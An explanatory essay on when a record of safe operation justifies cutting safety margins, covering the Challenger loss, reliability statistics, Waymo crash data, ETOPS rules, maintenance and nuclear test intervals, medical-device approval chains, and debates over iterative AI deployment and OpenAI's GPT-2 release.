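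NASA's 24 Shuttle flights without a loss barely favor the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight over an estimate of 1 in 100. If the true rate was 1 in 100, NASA had a 79 percent chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 99.98 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.27 in the managers' favor. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up 56 percent sure of the managers' figure. For a ratio of 20 to 1, NASA would have needed 299 clean flights, more than twice as many as the Shuttle ever flew.

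A loss is much stronger evidence than a safe flight. A loss was a thousand times more likely at the engineers' rate than at the managers', so the loss on the 25th flight outweighed the evidence from the previous 24 many times over.

Experience with other rockets was also more informative than the Shuttle's 24 flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature solid-fuel rocket. The Shuttle had two, which suggested that a booster would fail on about 1 in 25 flights. A uniform prior updated on 23 clean flights gives the same estimate. If we treat the older rockets as worth that much evidence and add the Shuttle's 24 flights, the estimate falls to 1 in 49, about twice the engineers' figure and 2,000 times the managers'.

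Feynman also pointed out that if the failure rate isn't tiny, there should be problems and near failures along the way. Shuttle flights had plenty of these, including the burned O-rings, so the record was clean only in the sense that NASA had not lost a vehicle.

### Conditions for trusting the arithmetic

The formulas assume that the system hasn't changed, that people will use it in similar conditions, and that they would have noticed a failure. Learning from experience also works only if people can tolerate the harm from a few failures.

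*Challenger*'s last launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier launch, so NASA's record included no comparable flights. For conditions no one has tried, people can only reason from physics, tests or other systems.

Unnoticed failures make a record look cleaner than it is. If people detect only a fraction *d* of failures, the shortcut for the upper bound on the true rate becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so the bound doubles if they detect only half. American regulators estimate, for example, that 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage go unreported to the police.

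To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a company needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, it should expect about three failures in that many uses. Three failures are tolerable for a label printer but not for a chemical plant, where each can do much more harm.

### Counting a record while changing the system

Suppose a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has worked 1,000 times. The company then removes a safeguard, which raises the rate to 1 in 100, and has 20 more clean uses. At the new rate, the chance of 20 clean uses in a row is 82 percent. If the company counts all 1,020 uses, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.29 percent, less than a third of the true rate. If it counts only the 20 uses since the change, the bound is 14 percent, which is correct but too high to help a manager justify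 removing another safeguard.

The error grows when every success leads to another cut in the safety margin. The imaginary rocket company described earlier raised its failure rate by a tenth after each clean launch, starting at 0.1 percent.

| Clean launches so far | Bayesian estimate | 95% upper bound | True rate at the latest launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 25.9% | 0.24% |
| 25 | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.98% |
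| 45 | 2.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

The estimated risk falls as the rocket becomes more dangerous because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. By the 45th launch, the true rate is above the estimate's upper bound.

NASA was also changing the Shuttle as its flight record grew. Only seven earlier flights had used the same nozzle-joint leak test as *Challenger*'s last flight. With 95 percent confidence, seven clean flights show only that the chance of failure per flight was below about 35 percent.

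Changes can also make an old record too pessimistic. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engines in roughly 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had probably fixed many of the early faults, so the average over the whole period overstated the danger. Feynman still thought at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds, a rate of about one per 500 missions for each engine.

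Restarting the count after every change would discard useful information, since a new version usually has a lot in common with the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how many extra miles a driverless car needs after it moves to a new city or gets new software, which depends on how sure the assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90 percent sure of this. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence in meeting the safety target is 84.4 percent without older evidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 percent, and the gain levels off because a longer old record can't show whether the two settings are comparable.

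### Why testing can't confirm very low failure rates

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what clean records can show in industries where a failure could kill hundreds of people. Civil aviation often required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

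If software has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and an observer started with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000. An even chance of another billion hours would require a billion clean hours first, which would take one computer 114,000 years or a thousand computers 114 years.

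An observer can begin with more confidence, but then the test adds little to it. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in that median before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults has similar limits because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In one command and control system, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, so engineers can fully trust it only after another long stretch without failure.

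A company's history of good products gives only limited assurance about its next one. If its last ten projects all met the required standard and nothing else is known, the same Bayesian formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are, so even this calculation may be too favorable.

Engineers can put three times the expected load on a beam and learn in an afternoon what would take centuries of normal traffic to reveal, because a beam that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one. Software can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next one, which may look no harder than the others, so engineers can't build in spare strength in the same way.

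Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design systems so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A company could check that figure by running about 30,000 test demands without a failure, if the tests resembled real emergencies, and rely on separate safety equipment for the rest of the protection.

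### Extending operation a little at a time

Operators often need confidence only in a system's next few months, rather than its whole lifetime. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), confidence in the first six months with a small fleet is enough to begin flying a new airliner. Safe flights in those months then support confidence in the next six months with more aircraft.

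A modest record of safe operation is strong evidence against a terrible design. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10 percent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on the first flight of a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it because the model might be a bad one. After 100 safe flights the risk is about 1 in 2,600, and after 1,000 it is about 1 in 7 million, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that assessors should include this kind of doubt in their risk figures, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the original assessment was badly wrong.

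In practice, nobody knows how bad the bad models are. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) addresses this problem with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as a 90 percent chance that the system will never cause an accident. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

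Let *x* be the chance that a flawed system would have survived the record so far. If the assessor is 90 percent sure there is no flaw, the chance of no accident over the next stretch, five times as long as the record, is

(0.9 + 0.1*x*⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The power is 6 because a flawed system has to survive the original stretch and five more. If *x* is close to 1, the flaw is so mild that the next stretch will probably be safe. If *x* is close to 0, a flawed system would already have failed. The worst case is at about *x* = 0.69, where a flawed system would probably have survived until now but has only an 11 percent chance of surviving all six stretches. The formula then gives 94 percent, which is the main result. It depends on the ratio of future to past use, not on the length of the record.

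| Initial belief that the system will never cause an accident | Chance of a safe period as long as the record | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

How much assurance a clean record gives depends mostly on how strongly the assessor already believed the system was flawless. An assessor who starts out only 50 percent sure gets much weaker assurance from the same record. Even 94 percent assurance leaves a 6 percent chance of an accident, which may be far too high if the accident could kill many people. One accident also reduces the belief in a flawless system to zero, so the calculation can't continue in the same form. If the company replaces the vehicle or sends it somewhere harder, the initial belief no longer applies, because it was about a different system.

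In a 2022 follow-up paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turn the result into a guide for expanding a fleet. They call the amount of future use that keeps the risk below a chosen limit the *confidence horizon*. A fleet of 1,000 cars that runs for a year without an accident has 1,000 car-years of experience. If the horizon is five times that, or 5,000 car-years, the fleet reaches it in five years at its current size, but in one month if it grows to 60,000 cars. A company that expands quickly after a good year can therefore reach its horizon much sooner.

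### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to settle some questions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of these miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

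Waymo's data by city show how much mileage matters. Through March 2026, its cars had about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 50, and three of its five cities had none.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | less than 0.1% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 7% |
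| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 29% |

Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so it can describe its rate in each city as 100 percent lower than the human rate. This is strong evidence that its cars are safer in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta ordinary human drivers would also have had no serious crashes over the same distance more than a quarter of the time.

Fatal accidents are rarer still, at roughly one per 100 million miles for American drivers. A company would need about 275 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars do at least as well. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million would be enough for an assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than American drivers. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically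 significant result.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software and hardware. It drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. Human drivers would have had around 11 serious crashes over that distance, so three months of data would reveal a new version that had serious crashes as often as people do. But a version with the human rate of fatal accidents would have a 61 percent chance of having none in that distance. Waymo therefore also tests each new version against set criteria before release, and uses the road record to check that those tests are working.

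The comparison excludes freeways, and the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore a good reason to relax precautions on similar city streets, but a much weaker reason to do so on a snowy highway.

### When a cut is worth the risk

A record can show that a failure is unlikely, but whether to cut a margin also depends on the money saved and the harm at stake. The expected-cost rule is to make the cut when

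saving per use > added probability of failure per use × harm from a failure

Suppose a launch company spends $200,000 on an inspection before every launch, and losing a rocket would cause $500 million in harm. The inspection is worth its cost if skipping it would raise the chance of losing the rocket by more than 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500.

The company's clean launches are weak evidence about the risk of skipping the inspection, because it inspected the rocket before all of them. The inspection reports are more useful. If 300 inspections in a row have found nothing, the upper bound on how often there is a fault to find is about 1 percent, and the Bayesian estimate is about 0.33 percent. If one in ten such faults would destroy the rocket, the expected cost of skipping the inspection is $166,000 per launch by the Bayesian estimate, which is less than the saving, but as much as $500,000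 by the upper bound.

Strictly applied, the rule uses the best estimate, which supports the cut after about 250 clean inspections. A company that wants 95 percent confidence should wait for about 750. The longer wait makes more sense when the company can't easily reverse the cut, or when the one-in-ten figure is a guess. Inspections may also prevent faults they never find, because technicians take more care when they know someone will check their work. Trying the cut on a few launches wouldn't reveal the loss of that care, since those launches would usually be clean even if the failure rate rose a lot.

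The decision is much easier when failures are cheap and frequent. A parcel company that spends 10 cents checking each label, when a wrong label costs $20, can skip the check on 2,000 parcels and count how many go astray. If fewer than 10 extra parcels do, the check isn't worth its cost. The company will know within days, and the mistakes will have cost it a few hundred dollars at most.

A clean record doesn't always show whether a safety margin was needed. A bridge that has stood for 40 years with twice the strength its designers thought necessary may never have used the extra strength, or may have needed most of it in one storm. Unless instruments recorded the loads, the clean record is consistent with either. Engineers who measure the loads can estimate the added risk of a lighter bridge far better than those who only count the years, though their measurements won't cover kinds of load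 the bridge has never been under.

The result also depends on whose harm the company counts. If the rocket company would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 million of a $500 million loss, its own break-even risk is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 2,500. A cut that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 would then save it money on average, while people who had no say in the decision bore most of the expected harm.

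## Margins reduced by rule in aviation and other industries

Accounts of disasters leave out the cases where people cut safety margins after a good record and no accident followed. Some of the best-documented cases are in aviation, because regulators there wrote down in advance how good the record had to be before a margin could be cut.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

For decades, American rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the speed a plane can fly on one engine. This margin reduced the chance that the second engine would fail before the crew could land. It also forced detours on ocean routes, and airlines asked for a longer limit as engines became more reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, allowed the first exceptions in 1977, for flights over the Caribbean up to 75 minutes from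 an airport, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). Flights beyond the old limit became known as ETOPS, which now stands for "extended operations".

The table shows the later steps. Each shutdown rate is a 12-month average for all planes in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. Most of the rates come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

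| Limit | First allowed | Highest rate of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline needs first | Relative chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | A year with that plane and engine | 1 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes | 0.24 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | Approval for 180 minutes | 0.28 |
| Over 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes | 0.11 (at 330 minutes) |

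To calculate the last column, suppose each engine has a chance *r* of shutting down in any hour, the flight lasts *H* hours, and the nearest airport is *T* hours away. The chance that either engine stops is about 2*rH*, and the chance that the other then stops on the way to the airport is about *rT*. The chance of losing both is therefore about 2*r*²*HT*. Doubling the distance from an airport doubles this risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it by three-quarters. The FAA let planes fly farther from an airport while lowering the risk it would accept.

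For an eight-hour flight at the 180-minute limit, the formula gives about a 1 in 52 million chance of losing both engines. This overstates the risk because it treats the plane as three hours from an airport for the whole flight. Airlines around the world made over 1,000 ETOPS flights a day in 2004, and at that pace they would lose both engines this way about once in 140 years, so a record without crashes couldn't show whether the limit was right. Shutdowns are common enough to count. A manufacturer normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before it applies, and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would mean five shutdowns in that time. An engine with twice that rate would have five or fewer only about 7 percent of the time.

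The FAA asked for new protections in return. A plane needed at least three independent generators, and its cargo fire suppression system had to last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion. Airlines had to add a special check before departure and limit work on both engines during the same maintenance visit, so that one mechanic's mistake wouldn't disable both. A manufacturer whose engine met the 120-minute standard but not the 180-minute one had to list repairs that would bring the engine's shutdown rate down to 0.02.

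ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA had once thought 0.02 was the best the industry could achieve. It credits better designs and the maintenance that manufacturers introduced to stay within the limits. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but the smaller margin clearly didn't make people careless about them.

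### When the shutdown rate rises

If the worldwide rate exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will bring it down, and it can order repairs or withdraw approval. Each airline also has its own, slightly looser trigger for reviewing its whole operation. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, lists this trigger as 0.05 for the 120-minute limit and 0.03 for the next step.

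An airline that exceeds the trigger is investigated but doesn't automatically lose its approval, because one shutdown can distort a small fleet's rate. In the FAA's example, a fleet of 100 planes flying 10 hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01. A fleet of 10 would be above 0.01 for a whole year after a single shutdown.

Airlines also disputed which events should count as shutdowns. The FAA decided to count cases where a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on, even if it then runs normally. It doesn't count cases where the engine's control system restarts the engine automatically, or where the engine keeps running without enough thrust. Those low-thrust failures matter a great deal over an ocean, and although they aren't counted, manufacturers must list them in their applications.

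The formula also assumes that one engine's failure doesn't affect the other. In April 2018, the FAA found that this was wrong for some Boeing 787s. When one engine fails, the crew runs the other at high thrust for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), long periods at high thrust could make certain compressor blades in Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines vibrate until they broke. Several engines had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found many cracked blades. If the remaining engine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion, the risk of losing both would be about 17 times what the formula gives at a shutdown rate of 0.02, and the shutdown rate would not reflect the added risk.

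According to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), the FAA cut the limit for these planes from 330 to 140 minutes. The agency skipped the usual public comment period and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. In January 2019 the FAA (2019) restricted planes with more versions of the engine. The warning came from Rolls-Royce's study of the blades, so ETOPS depended on engineers investigating the causes of failures as well as counting them.

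Some dangers don't appear in the shutdown rate. In August 2001, a twin-engine airliner landed without power at an airport in the eastern Atlantic because its crew hadn't realized that fuel was leaking. The FAA's 2007 rule required new ETOPS designs to warn the crew of low fuel while they could still divert.

Operators of planes with three or four engines opposed parts of that rule, arguing that 35 years of safe flying showed they didn't need it. The FAA replied that airlines were now flying more polar routes and that the American military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak and Wake Island. Boeing had calculated that if a four-engine plane lost cabin pressure in the middle of a 16-hour flight, it might not have enough fuel to reach either end at low altitude. The FAA applied the rule to these planes on passenger flights more than 180 minutes from an airport, but accepted that their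 engines were reliable enough without the extra maintenance.

### Running parts past their overhaul age

Airlines once removed and rebuilt many parts at fixed ages because they assumed that older parts fail more often. In the 1960s, engineers at United Air Lines tested this assumption by letting parts get older while they watched for trouble. Hyde (1965) met several of these engineers, including Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, and describes their methods in *Report on Visit to Four North American Airlines*.

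United regularly inspected a sample of its oldest engines and let the others keep running. A clean record up to 6,000 hours is little evidence of what will happen at 7,000, but the oldest engines get there first, so a fault that comes with age should show up in a few engines before most of the fleet is old enough to have it. United's standards were 0.3 shutdowns and 0.5 early removals per 1,000 engine-hours. It stopped raising the age engines could reach if they missed these standards because of a serious fault that seemed to come with age and had no quick fix.

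For some other parts, United did not raise the limit until enough of them had reached it. When Hyde visited, it was holding cabin turbocompressors at 8,900 hours and had only recently let Freon compressors go past 6,600. United sent reports on these programs to the FAA and invited FAA officials to some of the meetings.

Nowlan and Heap's 1978 report *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, as quoted by the building design guide WBDG, concluded that age limits alone would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". About 89 percent of the types of part they studied showed no wear-out that a limit could prevent. Many failed most often soon after installation, so an overhaul could cause the failure it was supposed to prevent. The first maintenance program for the DC-8 airliner scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the program for the later DC-10 scheduled them for seven.

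The US Navy also dropped many scheduled overhauls on its submarines after finding no link between age and failure in most of the parts it studied. For one part with a slight trend, Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that the failure rate would take 33 years to rise from 10 to 20 percent a year. It warns that the Navy can't use the data to predict failures beyond the ages studied, so it will have to look again as the parts get older.

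Under the FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018), which the agency updated in July 2026, American airlines with an accepted program can change many maintenance intervals without asking first, though the FAA can review the changes later. They can't use this freedom to delete tasks that prevent failures with a direct effect on safety. The guidance also limits which clean inspections can justify a longer interval, because finding nothing wrong with a part at 5,000 hours is little evidence of its condition at a 7,500-hour limit. Those inspections should take place at 90 percent of the current interval on average, and never below 80 percent, although a fault found earlier still counts as a warning.

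The National Transportation Safety Board found that longer maintenance intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed 88 people in January 2000. The threads had worn away in the nut around a large screw that moved the MD-83's horizontal tail. Between 1987 and 1996, Alaska had lengthened the time between greasings from about 500 flight hours to about 2,550. It had also lengthened the time between checks for wear from about 5,000 hours to about 9,550. Longer gaps between greasings made it more dangerous to miss one or do it badly, and less frequent checks gave mechanics fewer chances to notice the wear.

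Hyde's report describes a weakness that could produce such a result. When United lengthened the interval between its basic checks, the intervals for many parts grew automatically. The FAA asked for separate justification only for parts that failed at least once every 2,000 hours, a threshold that would miss a part that rarely fails but whose failure would destroy the plane.

### Testing nuclear equipment less often

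Nuclear plants regularly test the pumps, valves and diesel generators that they keep on standby for emergencies. If a standby pump breaks, nobody may know until the next test. A pump that breaks at a rate of λ per hour and is tested every *T* hours is out of order about λ*T*/2 of the time. But repeated fast test starts from cold wear out diesel generators, and a mistake during a test can shut down the reactor.

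In 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a guide for judging such changes by their calculated effect on the risk of reactor core damage. It treats an increase of less than one in a million per reactor per year as very small. Plants that adopt a later program can choose their own test intervals using a method the commission has approved. They must assess each change, keep a running total of the added risk and monitor the equipment afterward.

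Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps that each break about once in 100,000 idle hours, and it starts testing them every three months instead of every month. The share of time each pump is out of order rises from 0.37 to 1.1 percent, and the chance that both are out rises from about 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 8,300. If the plant needs the pumps once in 200 years, and would damage its core without them, the change raises the yearly risk of core damage by about 1 in 1.9 million, which is within the limit. But if 5 percent of breakdowns disable both pumps at once, for example because a crew made the same mistake on each, the added risk is about 1 in 430,000, more than twice the limit. Engineers include such shared failures in their calculations, but have to estimate their frequency from a small number of events.

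The same kind of reasoning has reduced how often plants test the whole containment building for leaks. Plants used to do this test about three times in ten years. In 1995, those with good results were allowed to do it once in ten years, and later once in fifteen. Plants still test individual seals and valves more often, and these smaller tests find the great majority of leaks.

In 2001 the commission wanted plants to check the nozzles on top of their reactors for cracks by the end of the year. It let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wait until February 2002, partly because of a similar risk calculation, which covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the steel around them. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the reactor's pressure. For years, staff had been changing air filters clogged with rust, and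 they had grown used to this sign of corrosion.

### What the schemes have in common

| Feature | ETOPS | Overhaul intervals | Nuclear test intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | Engine shutdown rate | Shutdown and early removal rates | Calculated rise in core-damage risk |
| Small faults counted | Shutdowns and their causes | Wear in the oldest parts | Equipment that fails a test |
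| Size of each step | One longer limit, usually after a year | Older ages, as samples allow | One interval at a time |
| Outside approver | FAA | FAA, now often after the change | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Way back | Shorter limit | Hold or shorten the interval | Test more often again |

NASA's treatment of the Shuttle's booster joints lacked most of these features. The group that wanted to keep flying set its own limit on damage and then raised it, while NASA made several other changes to the boosters.

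At both Alaska Airlines and Davis-Besse, an outside approver agreed to the change, but that didn't prevent the trouble. Nobody at Davis-Besse was measuring the steel that was corroding, and Alaska's mechanics had last measured the wear on the nut in 1997, more than two years before the crash. These two cases suggest that measuring the right fault often enough matters more than outside approval, but they are too few to settle it. The successful schemes have all five features, so they don't show which ones a company could safely drop.

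Some margins are much easier to restore than others. The FAA estimated that changing a 787's flight manual would take an hour of work and cost $85, though flying the longer routes would cost airlines far more. A company that has dismissed its most experienced inspectors can't get them back as quickly.

### High reliability organizations

Some researchers argue that organizations can stay alert through long safe periods because of how their people work. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these *high reliability organizations*. Roberts suggested that an organization qualifies if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not.

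Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described the habits of such organizations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People treat small errors as symptoms of something larger and distrust simple explanations. They watch daily operations closely and practice recovering from trouble. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. In one example from the book, a sailor on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent the airborne planes to bases ashore until the crew found the tool, and praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day. Crews who see this have a reason to keep reporting small problems, even after years without an accident.

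But the Berkeley researchers chose these organizations because they had succeeded. Geddes's objection to studying only fast-growing countries applies here too, since nobody had checked how many organizations with the same habits had disasters. A long safe record may also hide trouble. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in the American military's control of nuclear weapons, although it had never led to an accidental nuclear war.

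These organizations also had generous resources. The Navy and air traffic control ran on public money, and Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that owned Diablo Canyon, had little competition. They could pay for spare staff and constant training, and faced less of the pressure to economize that Rasmussen describes. Marcus and Nichols studied Medallion Juncture, a nuclear plant with a world-class reputation and many of the same habits. Its performance declined after its owner cut the budget. Pacific Gas and Electric also ran a gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. The good habits at its nuclear plant, which has government inspectors on site every day, evidently didn't spread through the company.

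Later work on hospitals avoids part of the selection problem by comparing many similar units. In a 2007 study, Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units about how often their colleagues did things like discuss mistakes and look for what could go wrong. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. The link may be stronger than it looks, because units that discuss mistakes openly should also report more of them. But better-staffed units may have both more time to talk and fewer errors, and six months is too short to show whether the habits would last through ten quiet years.

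## Whether small steps between AI releases hide a large total risk

Aviation regulators set a limit on engine shutdowns in advance and judged each longer ocean route against it. AI developers release new versions every few months, and checking whether each one is much riskier than the last is an easier test than checking it against a fixed limit.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company will release any version that is at most 10 percent riskier than the one before, and each new version reaches that limit.

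| Updates since the first version | Risk compared with the first version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 6.7 times |
| 30 | 17 times |

By the tenth update the risk is 2.6 times its original level, though no update raised it by more than 10 percent. This company would struggle to notice a single step, like the imaginary rocket company with its small cuts. If the first version fails seriously in one test out of 10,000, detecting a 10 percent rise takes about 16 million tests of each version, but detecting the 2.6-fold rise between the first version and the tenth update takes about 110,000. A company that keeps its first version and tests against it can therefore find a drift that it would almost certainly miss by comparing each version only with the one before.

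The illustration shows only what the rule would allow. Actual risk may not rise at every step, because a company may fix more faults than it adds.

### A hip implant and its ancestors

American law has allowed this kind of chain for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. The older device, called the predicate, may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

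In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced the predicates of one such device, DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The predicates went back through 95 devices and more than five decades to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, which surgeons had since abandoned because too many failed. Nobody had tested the ASR XL in a clinical trial before it went on sale. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

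Ardaugh and colleagues chose this hip because it had failed, so their case can't show how often such chains go wrong. A 2023 study in *JAMA* is better evidence, because it compared recalled devices with similar ones that had not been recalled. Devices whose predicate had been through the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. This suggests that a new device often inherits a flaw from its predicate, which is a different problem from many small increases adding up. Both problems arise because a manufacturer can satisfy the rule by showing that a device resembles an earlier one, without showing that the earlier one was safe. In 2016 the FDA began requiring makers of metal-on-metal total hips to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness instead.

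### The case for small steps

The best-known defense of small steps in AI is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap, which developers could prepare for only by rehearsing on much weaker systems. It now expects steady progress, in which the current system is the best guide to the next one. It therefore uses *iterative deployment*, releasing systems in successive steps so that the developer and the public can learn from each release about the next. Users find misuses that nobody in the laboratory thought of, and society has time to adapt.

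This is a strong argument. In the illustration, one big release with 2.6 times the original risk would expose the public to the whole increase at once. Ten small releases would reach the same total, but the company might discover a problem after the fourth, when the risk is up by 46 percent, and stop there. Small steps are safer than one large one if someone measures the total risk and is willing to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment on much the same condition, that developers use their releases partly to learn when to stop.

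In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It didn't give a measurement that would trigger the change. OpenAI's March 2025 statement leaves hard tradeoffs to the company's safety framework and concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

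Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Fortune that the method works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's models would always be so small. Relying on a clean safety record also requires new models to be similar to old ones.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI supported its new view with the example of GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. The 2025 statement describes this as treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". In an earlier wording, which thezvi quotes, the caution was "disproportionate".

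Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the release was an early example of iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He also denied that anyone's caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

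The history supports Brundage. Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes a "staged release" in which OpenAI gradually published more capable models. The company released four sizes of GPT-2 between February and November 2019.

Whether the caution was excessive is harder to judge. Nothing terrible followed the full release, and Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a similar model for about $20. But OpenAI learned that GPT-2 was fairly harmless partly by releasing it in stages, and people tend to judge a decision by its outcome. The precaution delayed researchers by some months. That delay would have been worthwhile if there had been even a small chance of serious misuse, and nobody in early 2019 had much evidence about that chance.

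Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the statement implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to justify caution, and that otherwise a company should keep releasing. In the illustration, a test too small to detect a 10 percent rise counts in favor of release if critics have to prove danger, and the company can keep releasing indefinitely. If the company has to prove safety, the same test counts for very little, so it has to run a better one or compare the new model with a fixed standard.

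The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. Learning from each release is little help against a failure that nobody would survive to learn from. OpenAI would presumably reply that waiting also prevents people from learning how real systems fail. The disagreement is largely about whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

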